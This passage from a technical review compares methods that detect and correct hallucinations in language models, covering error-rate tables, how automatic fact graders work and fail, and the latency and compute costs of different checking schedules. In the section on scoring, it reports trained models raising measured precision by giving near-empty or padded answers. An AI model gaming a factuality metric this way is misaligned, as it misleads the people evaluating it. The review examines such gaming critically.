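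Unverifiable claims cause a similar problem, because Obeso and colleagues count them as hallucinated and Prasad and colleagues do not. Of the nearly 5 million entities that Prasad and colleagues labeled to build their system, 22.9% were unsupported and another 11.6% lacked enough information for a verdict. Counting the second group would raise the hallucination rate from 22.9% to 34.5%. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Under a looser definition, a hedged error such as "I'm not sure, but maybe Oxford" can also count as a hallucination.

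The table restates results from earlier sections as the share of all graded items that were errors. It also includes a test from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), in which models with web search could use a tool to check the links they cite.

| System | Model | Errors counted | Before | Change in points | Relative change |
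|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVER, from memory | GPT-3.5 Turbo | unsupported claims, biographies | 28.2% | −3.4 | −12% |
| EVER, after retrieval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | unsupported claims, biographies | 7.3% | −3.1 | −42% |
| EVER, with search | Llama 2 7B | unsupported claims, biographies | 63.2% | −40.1 | −63% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Llama 65B | unsupported claims, biographies | 44.1% | −15.5 | −35% |
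| Chain-of-Verification | Llama 3 8B | unsupported claims, biographies | 40.2% | +4.3 | +11% |
| RARR | Llama 3 8B | unsupported claims, biographies | 40.2% | −20.2 | −50% |
| SERC | Llama 3 8B | unsupported claims, biographies | 40.2% | −25.9 | −64% |
| DSVD | Llama 3 8B | unsupported claims, biographies | 64.1% | −1.8 | −3% |
| FactCorrector | Llama 3.3 70B as editor | unsupported claims, explanations | 22% | −19 | −86% |
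| RLFR | Gemma 3 12B | false entities, long answers | 27.6% | −15.1 | −55% |
| Equation checker | Qwen3-30B | wrong answers, mathematics | 37.6% | −5.6 | −15% |
| VeriFY | Gemma 2 9B | wrong answers, trivia | 22.0% | −12.0 | −55% |
| Probe that stops the answer | Llama 3.3 70B | wrong answers, hard questions | 54.9% | −45.4 | −83% |
| Link checker | GPT-5.1 | links that do not work | 16.0% | −15.4 | −96% |
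| Link checker | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | links that do not work | 4.9% | −4.1 | −84% |

Streaming-VR is missing because the score that Ko and colleagues used does not convert into a share of false statements.

Even the biography rows are hard to compare. Two research groups used FActScore to test Llama 3 8B on biographies without any correction, and one found 40.2% of its claims unsupported while the other found 64.1%. That gap is nearly as large as SERC's whole improvement. Comparisons within one experiment, such as SERC against RARR, are safer.

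The benefit of checking also depends on whether the model already retrieves documents before writing. Retrieval alone lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of unsupported claims from 28.2% to 7.3%, a 74% reduction. EVER with search lowered it by 80% from the same starting point. A developer who already uses retrieval should therefore expect a reduction closer to the 42% in the table, or only about 3 percentage points.

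### How automatic graders score a long answer

Most of the figures for long texts come from automatic graders, because people rarely have time to check thousands of claims. These graders work much like the post-generation checkers they evaluate. In FActScore, one model splits a biography into claims, and another decides whether the Wikipedia passages retrieved for each claim support it.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two successors that cover other subjects, SAFE and VeriScore. SAFE rewrites vague claims so that each makes sense alone, discards those irrelevant to the question and checks the rest with web searches. VeriScore omits the relevance step because its developers argued that it also discards many claims worth checking. It extracts only claims that evidence could settle, uses the surrounding sentences to work out who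 pronouns such as "she" refer to, and compares each claim with search results. A faster version, VeriFastScore, uses a single trained model to extract and judge all the claims together.

Precision alone rewards short answers, so researchers who use SAFE or VeriScore often add a measure of how much the answer covers. If a grader finds T claims and evidence supports S of them, then

P = S/T, R_K = min(1, S/K), F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

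In F1@K, K is the number of supported claims expected in a full answer. With K = 20, the one-claim answer "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" has a precision of 1 but an F1@K of about 0.10. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75 on both. The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. VeriScore usually sets K to the median number of claims among the models being compared, and Amatya and colleagues found that adding or removing models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

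### Scoring better by saying less

Amatya and colleagues tested five methods that train a model to be more factual rather than check its finished text. The same graders measure both kinds of method. Results for one of the five, FAITH, show that precision can be misleading. FAITH made Llama-3.1-8B give extremely short answers. The resulting biographies had a precision of 37.4%, higher than the untrained model's 35.1% and the other four methods' scores, but they contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model.

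Measured precision can depend heavily on how answers with no claims are scored. On a set of general factual questions, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when such answers counted as zero and 78.1% when they were excluded.

A model can also score well by padding its answer with safe statements. *Core* (2024) suggests that obvious or repeated facts could raise precision. For example, a biography of Curie might add that Warsaw is in Poland. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about 40% of the long answers from every method except FAITH. When they removed claims that a language model judged irrelevant, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. Those drops are probably too large, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

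Grading each claim separately misses errors that come from combining true claims about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes the lives of two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a figure in American football. Wikipedia supports each claim for one Hanley or the other, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, although no such person existed.

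Counting claims helps to show whether a system has improved an answer or only shortened it. With RLFR's corrections left in the text, the average number of checkable entities per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1, while the number of false ones fell from 17.5 to 9.6. Entities not labeled false rose from about 46 to 49.5. The 9.6 includes errors that the corrections resolved. With those excluded, the number of false entities per answer fell by 58% and the share of entities that were false fell by 55%, so shorter answers explain little of the reduction. These counts can't rule out that the model chose safer details.

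The 58% figure accounts for some of the harm from mistaken interventions. RLFR's probes wrongly flagged about 0.9 entities per answer, and the trained model corrected or retracted all of them. Prasad and colleagues counted each of these as a new hallucination, but this may miss wider damage. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken intervention disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, the model denied knowing the Supreme Court case it was describing and then kept retracting what it wrote about it.

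### How often the graders are wrong

Obeso and colleagues audited the Claude labels they used to train and test their probes. A person independently searched the web to check 50 labeled entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

Obeso and colleagues' larger test planted errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, and Claude had 80.6% recall and a false positive rate of 15.8%. Claude correctly labeled every phrase it selected that contained a planted error, so all 175 misses were phrases it never selected for checking. Obeso and colleagues think performance on real answers may be worse, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to verify. Claude also sometimes labeled text that was not in the answer, such as an invented sentence about an investment in Facebook. The software discards any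 label that does not match the original wording.

Labeling errors of this size can hide much of a real improvement. If both error rates applied to every entity, a text with 20% false entities would appear to have 28.8%, since 0.806 × 20 + 0.158 × 80 = 28.8. If a system then halved the true share to 10%, the measured share would fall only to 22.3%, a reduction of about 23%.

VeriScore also tends to reject true claims. In a study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore's verdicts matched their consensus on 84%. On claims where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One reason is that VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support for it. When Amatya and colleagues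 replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed.

This bias probably favors systems that delete whatever they cannot verify, such as SERC and FactCorrector (Carnerero-Cano and colleagues). When they delete a true claim because they can't find evidence for it, a grader that also can't find the evidence counts the deletion as an improvement.

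#### One model as both teacher and examiner

The risk is greater when one model both labels the training data and grades the result, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for RLFR. Suppose Gemini labels as true the false claim that Curie taught at Oxford. The probes learn from that label to score the claim as true, the trained model learns to leave it in, and Gemini then grades it as correct. Shared errors like this make a system look more effective than it is, while random grading errors tend to do the opposite.

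Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are consistent with one another "by construction". They checked more than 500 examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but do not report a rate of agreement.

Obeso and colleagues tested part of this risk by having a second model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 answers. Their probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored an AUC of 0.92 on those labels and 0.91 on the original ones from Claude Sonnet 4, so the result did not depend on using Sonnet 4 as the grader. But both Claude models come from the same company and may share mistakes, so a grader from another developer, or a large sample checked by people, would give stronger evidence.

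### Do the gains carry over to current models?

Most of the systems in the table ran on models that are small, old or both. Independent attempts to repeat results in this field have also often fallen short of the original findings. Amatya and colleagues studied five training methods and could not fully reproduce the results of any of them. On a common set of tests, the only significant gains over the untrained model were a misleading gain in FAITH's precision and a rise of 0.017 in one method's F1@K on biographies. They used less training than the original papers, which may explain some of the failures.

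Kim, Gal and colleagues retested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model answered a question wrongly, they asked it again with different wording and settings. In 62% of cases, the model answered correctly at least once. In 36%, it was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. The methods corrected far fewer of these persistent errors. Methods that used outside knowledge fixed about 20% of the ones they detected, and the rest fixed almost none.

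Some of a published reduction may consist of errors that rephrasing the question would also have fixed. A simple instruction can also make a model express doubt. When Kim, Gal and colleagues told the model it could say "I don't know", the share of wrong answers that were persistent and confident fell from 36% to 4%, because the model now expressed uncertainty at least once. A fair test of a complicated system would include that instruction in the baseline.

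#### Error rates in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 answer more factual questions correctly than the models in these experiments, but they differ widely in how often they guess. On Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

The two Gemini 4 models guess at rates of 4% and 11%, far less often than other leading models. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

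The calculation leaves out the questions a model answered correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. The AA-Omniscience Index helps to recover the share of correct answers. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 48. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5 got more right, about 65%, but also more wrong, about 17%.

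When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. The company has since revised the test, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is large. The questions are deliberately difficult, and the results do not measure how often these models make false statements in ordinary use.

A model that makes only 5 errors in 100 statements cannot improve by 20 or 40 percentage points. A verifier could still remove a large share of those errors, but only if it finds them without flagging too many true statements. They may also be harder to find, because a model that already declines to answer when it is unsure makes most of its remaining mistakes confidently.

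#### Checking links on models with web search

Rao and colleagues' experiment is closer to current practice because it used three leading models of late 2025 that could search the web. Such models still invented sources, even with search. In a separate comparison of ten models and research agents, 3% to 13% of the links they cited did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so the pages probably never existed.

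In one study, models answered 435 expert-written questions with the help of a small program that requests a page and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. The models could check their links and replace bad ones several times. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The true rates are probably somewhat higher. Of the links that GPT-5.1 proposed, 2.4% were classed as dead or probably invented. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. At that rate, unclassified links would add 1 to 2 percentage points to each model's total.

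GPT-5.1 also seems to have cited much less with the tool. It averaged 46.4 links per question without the tool on the full set of questions, and 11.1 with it on the sample of 435. Claude's average fell from 28.3 to 18.4, while Gemini's barely changed, from 10.7 to 9.7. The percentages therefore reflect dropped links as well as bad sources replaced with good ones, though readers may want doubtful links dropped.

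The benefit depended on how well the model could use the tool. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. A stronger model may therefore gain more from the same tool, even though it makes fewer errors without it.

Checking links is much easier than checking claims, because a server's reply usually shows whether a page exists. But a link checker does not read the page, so if a model cites a real biography of Marie Curie for the false statement that she taught at Oxford, the checker accepts the link and the statement stays in the output.

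## Computing cost and delay

Checking adds computation, delay and expense, which do not always rise together. DSVD, for example, rolls back the output when its detector fires. Guo and colleagues measured about 5% extra delay from the detector, excluding rollbacks. Each rollback deletes ten tokens and generates five 20-token continuations, so the model generates 100 tokens to advance the answer by ten. For a 200-token answer with three rollbacks, it would generate 470 tokens, more than twice as many as without checking. But it can generate the five continuations in parallel, so generation would take about as long as for 230 tokens, or 15% longer than without checking.

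Total computation, which includes discarded text, needs to be measured separately from total time. Someone waiting for an answer may care more about how soon the first checked sentence appears than about either total. The bill depends on what the provider charges for, which may be processor hours, tokens or searches.

### One sentence, many requests

The sentence about Marie Curie's birth, prizes and teaching contains four claims. To check it, EVER prompts the model once to list the concepts and once to write the questions, if one prompt can cover them all. For each claim, it then runs one search and makes one model call for a verdict, which brings the total to six calls and four searches. If the claim about Oxford fails, EVER makes another call to repair the sentence and checks the new version in the same way, for a total of 13 calls and eight searches. Ten such sentences need at least 60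 calls and 40 searches, even if every claim passes.

Delay depends more on the longest chain of steps than on the number of requests. A system can look up four claims from a sentence at the same time, and Kang and colleagues attribute EVER's speed partly to this. However, the system can't finish checking the sentence until the slowest search is done. If each search independently has a 5% chance of a long delay, the chance of at least one long delay is 19% with four searches and 87% with 40.

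### Three ways to schedule the checks

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each of which takes 1 second to write and 2 seconds to check. The verifier flags two sentences, which each take 1 second to rewrite.

A system that checks after writing all ten sentences spends 10 seconds writing, 2 seconds checking all the sentences at once and 1 second rewriting both flagged ones, for a total of 13 seconds. A system that stops to check each sentence spends 3 seconds per sentence and 2 more seconds on rewriting, for a total of 32 seconds.

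With asynchronous checking, the model has written two more sentences by the time a check fails, and the software discards them. Each flag therefore adds 3 seconds, 2 for the discarded sentences and 1 for rewriting. Without flags, the system would take 12 seconds to write ten sentences and wait for the last check. The two flags bring the total to 18 seconds.

| | Checking afterwards | Stopping after each sentence | Asynchronous checking |
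|---|---|---|---|
| First checked sentence, if it passes | 12 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total time, none flagged | 12 s | 30 s | 12 s |
| Total time, one flagged | 13 s | 31 s | 15 s |
| Total time, two flagged | 13 s | 32 s | 18 s |
| Total time, five flagged | 13 s | 35 s | 27 s |
| Total time, nine flagged | 13 s | 39 s | 39 s |
| Sentences written, two flagged | 12 | 12 | 16 |

For N sentences, of which f fail, let w be the time to write one, c the time to check it and r the time to rewrite it. With at least one flag, the total times are

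afterwards: Nw + c + r

stopping: N(w + c) + fr

asynchronous: Nw + c + f(c + r)

A flagged sentence takes 4 seconds under either kind of early checking. A sentence that passes takes 3 seconds if the model stops for the check but only 1 second if it keeps writing. Asynchronous checking is therefore faster unless nearly every sentence fails, though it wastes more text as the share of flagged sentences rises.

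These figures hold if every check takes the same time, the last sentence passes, the computers can run all ten checks at once, and the system doesn't check the rewritten sentences. If it does check them and they pass, the total rises to 15 seconds for checking afterwards and to 36 for stopping after each sentence. It stays at 18 for asynchronous checking, because the model writes the next sentences during the extra checks.

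If correcting the first false sentence also prevented the second, asynchronous checking would take 15 seconds.

A system could instead check each sentence while the model is writing and repair it in place, without rolling back. It would finish in 12 or 13 seconds and still have a checked first sentence after 3 seconds. But the model would continue from its uncorrected text, so later sentences could still build on the error. Ko and colleagues assume a similar arrangement when they estimate how Streaming-VR would perform in live use. Their formula counts only the wait for the last sentence, which it sets to the longer of that sentence's checking time and its average repair time. But a repair can't begin until the sentence has failed its check, so the wait for a flagged last sentence would be the sum of the two times.

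### Measured running times

The table gives the average running times that Kang and colleagues measured with GPT-3.5 Turbo, in seconds per biography or question.

| Method | Biographies | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| RARR | 210.5 | not measured |
| CRITIC | not measured | 83.8 |
| IRCoT | not measured | 67.2 |
| EVER from memory | 195.7 | 73.6 |
| EVER with evidence for checking | 141.8 | 86.9 |
| Retrieval before writing, then EVER | 115.4 | 62.8 |

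RARR was the slowest method on biographies, although it checks the text after it is written. It edits the text for one retrieved passage at a time, whereas the 13-second example assumes that all repairs are made at once. The fastest version of EVER retrieved documents before writing, which may have saved time because a better draft needs fewer repairs. Kang and colleagues give no time for writing a biography without checking, so the delay that EVER adds is unknown. The measurements date from 2023, and models and search services have changed since then.

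Ko and colleagues couldn't run the writer, verifier and repairer of Streaming-VR at the same time, so they mainly counted the tokens that the repairer wrote. Repairing single sentences instead of whole answers cut these tokens by 39.8% on ASQA and 31.5% on QuoteSum. The reduction in all text generated is smaller. When Llama 3.1 8B answered ASQA questions from memory, its drafts averaged 101 tokens, whole-answer repair added 117 and sentence repair added 64, so sentence repair reduced the total by about 25%.

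They also timed the repair step for answers with a detected error, using Llama 3.1 8B as the repairer. Sentence repair took 3.07 seconds and whole-answer repair took 5.98, which gives the paper's 1.95-fold speed-up. A user would notice a smaller difference, because writing the draft takes the same time in both cases. If drafting took 5 seconds, for example, the whole process would be only about 1.4 times as fast with sentence repair.

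Ko and colleagues argue that Streaming-VR is always faster than whole-answer repair, even when its parts run one after another. They assume that one check takes less time than writing one token, which may be reasonable for a small classifier but not for a verifier that searches the web. In the test with Llama's answers from memory, sentence repair saved 54 tokens but needed three extra checks per answer, at four sentences per answer. It would be slower than whole-answer repair if each check took longer than writing 18 tokens, or about a third of a second at 50 tokens per second.

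### The cost of checking with code

A fast check leaves little text to discard when it finds an error. Elimelech and colleagues' equation checker uses 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time per check, and its rollbacks discarded an average of 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per answer, depending on the model. Most of the added computation comes from the model redoing its work after the feedback. With Qwen3-30B, the average answer grew from 3,320 to 3,520 tokens.

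With those 200 extra tokens per answer, Qwen3-30B used about 20,000 more tokens over 100 answers and got 5.6 more answers right. That is one more correct answer for every 3,600 extra tokens, roughly the length of one answer. Each additional correct answer took about two answers' worth of tokens for Gemma 4 12B and five for Qwen3-4B, which made less use of the corrections.

interwhen's costs vary more because it copies the text at intervals and has the model state its progress. Bhat and colleagues allowed very different lengths for these statements, and the total rose with the length:

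| Task | Tokens per statement of progress | Total tokens, compared with no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | about 20 | 62% |
| Maze | about 300 | 133% |
| Map | about 800 | 153% |

Early stopping also lowers the Game of 24 figure. The total was 103% to 109% on logic puzzles and 97% to 132% on tasks with a software agent. The agent figures exclude a small helper model that extracts a few values from users' messages.

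Generating several complete answers usually used tokens less efficiently than real-time verification. On the maze task, generating four answers with Qwen3-30B and picking the best took four times the tokens of a single answer and reached 88.6% accuracy, while one attempt with interwhen reached 97.7%.

Writing the verifiers adds a one-time cost for each policy. A strong language model wrote the telecom policy's verifiers in about 35,000 tokens, which cost about $2. Those for the safety benchmark cost about $1. A company also needs people to review the formal rules.

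### The price of searching

Search can cost far more, because a verifier may need at least one request per claim. Prasad and colleagues (2026) report that web search with Gemini 2.5 Pro costs $35 per 1,000 requests, or 3.5 cents each. Their model's answers each contained about 64 checkable entities, so one request per entity would cost about $2.24 per answer, not counting the charge for the model that judges the results.

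Grouping claims reduces the number of searches. If each of ten sentences contains four claims, searching for each claim separately costs $1.40 at 3.5 cents per search, while searching once per sentence, as in SERC, costs $0.35. The saving is worthwhile only if one query can find evidence for all four claims in a sentence.

A probe could also choose which claims to check by search. In the earlier example, where 5% of an answer's 64 entities were false, the probe flagged about eight, and searching for only those would cost about 29 cents. The search results could clear many of the false alarms, but the system would still miss any errors the probe did not flag. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more expensive verifier where a probe's result is uncertain, but did not test this.

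#### Training with probes instead of searches

Prasad and colleagues used the same search price to estimate how much the probes saved in training a model with RLFR to correct itself. Each of the first 300 training steps required scores for 32,768 responses, or about 9.8 million in total. At one search request per response, the fees would have been $344,064. Scoring with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 processors rented at $2.40 an hour each, for a total of $3,818, about a ninetieth of the search fees.

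The search estimate excludes the charge for Gemini's own text and treats its replies as instantaneous, which makes it too low. It could also be too high, because more accurate scores might have trained the model in fewer steps. The comparison also omits the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini labeled nearly 5 million entities for the project, and search fees would approach $175,000 at one request per entity, though the actual cost may have been lower if several entities shared a request. A developer can spread this cost by reusing the probes for further training on the same model.

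Both figures are for training and give little indication of the computing needed to answer a user. In use, the probes raised about six flags per answer. The full system generates 32 responses to each flag, or about 200 per answer. In the individual runs, the extra responses seemed to achieve little. The system reduced hallucinations by about 57% with one response per flag, compared with 58% when using the best of 32. The share of detected errors that the model corrected rose from 18% with one response to 22% with 32, but a developer short of computing power could reasonably skip the extra responses.

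### Competition for graphics processors

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which generate text for many users at once. To produce a token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve a whole batch of requests. A verifier's requests therefore add little delay if the batch has room, but if it is full, they wait in a queue or slow down other users' answers.

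Limited server capacity can change which schedule is fastest. In the ten-sentence example, checking afterwards runs ten checks at once, while asynchronous checking never runs more than two. If the server can run only two at a time, the ten checks take 10 seconds instead of 2. The total time for checking afterwards then rises from 13 seconds to about 21, while asynchronous checking still takes 18.

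With asynchronous checking, slow checks also increase the amount of text discarded after an error. If a busy server needs 4 seconds for each check, the model writes four sentences before an error is detected, and the total time rises from 18 to 24 seconds. Generating the discarded sentences also uses scarce server capacity that other requests could have used.

Bhat and colleagues did not report running times because their experiments shared servers, so delays depended on batching and queues. Their token counts measure only the amount of work, so a developer would have to test a system under realistic traffic to find out how long a user would wait.

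GPU memory is another constraint. In Ko and colleagues' setup, a writer with 8 billion parameters and a verifier with 7 billion needed about 44 gigabytes, of which the verifier took 28. A probe avoids the need for a second large model. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes selected responses equally well using activations from the trained model or the original, so a server doesn't have to hold both. Elimelech and colleagues run their algebra checks on CPUs, which leaves the GPUs free for writing.

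### Reusing computation after a rollback

A model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again to write the next token. The results for a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so after a rollback the software can delete the entries for the discarded tokens and keep the rest. The model then needs to process only the inserted feedback before it continues.

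Without the cache, the model has to reprocess all the text that remains after a rollback. Three rollbacks near the end of a 3,000-token solution would mean reprocessing roughly 9,000 tokens. This is much faster than generating 9,000 new tokens, because a model can process existing text in parallel, but it still uses GPU time. Developers who use a hosted model may have no direct control over the cache and may have to pay to send the text again.

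If the software corrects an early sentence but keeps the later ones, the model has to process the later ones again before it can continue, because their cached results depend on the old text. For example, if the software replaces "Oxford" with "Paris", the cached results for the next five sentences still depend on "Oxford". Rolling back to the error avoids this reprocessing, but the model then has to write new sentences in place of the later ones.

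Copies of a text can share a cache up to the point where they diverge, so in principle only the new tokens in interwhen's progress statements and DSVD's five continuations need processing. A separate verifier needs its own cache. Ko and colleagues count each sentence once when they compare the computing needed for verification, but their verifier also receives all the earlier sentences as context. Without a cache, checking ten sentences of equal length would require processing 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 sentence lengths instead of ten.

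### Holding text back or revising it in view

A system that holds each sentence back until it passes verification never shows a false statement that the verifier catches. In the asynchronous example, the first sentence appears after 3 seconds instead of 1. The rest follow at about one per second, with a pause of a few seconds around each flagged sentence.

Readers may not notice even longer delays. Someone who reads four words a second needs 5 seconds for a 20-word sentence. The system that stops after each sentence delivers a new one every 3 or 4 seconds, so it stays ahead of this reader even though it takes 32 seconds in total. Checking the answer after it is written takes less time overall, which suits a program that needs the whole answer before it can start work, but a reader has no checked text for the first 12 seconds.

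The alternative is to show the text immediately and correct it on screen. The sentence placing Curie at Oxford would then stay visible for 2 seconds before it changed, and the two sentences after it would disappear. By then, the reader might have copied the false statement, and a voice assistant would already have spoken it. Faster checks leave errors visible for less time. An algebra check that takes 25 milliseconds can remove a wrong equation before anyone has read it. DSVD deletes only the last ten tokens, so a display that stayed ten tokens behind the model would never show text that later disappeared. At 50 tokens per second, the delay would be 0.2 seconds, plus the time for any rollback.

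RLFR leaves the false claim in place and adds a correction or retraction after it. In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens' purchase of Alstom's railway signaling business in 2005. It then added that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in that year and advised the reader to check the source. The Commission actually blocked the merger in 2019. This approach can correct text that the reader has already seen, but the reader has to read both the error and the retraction. An answer contains about six such interruptions on average.
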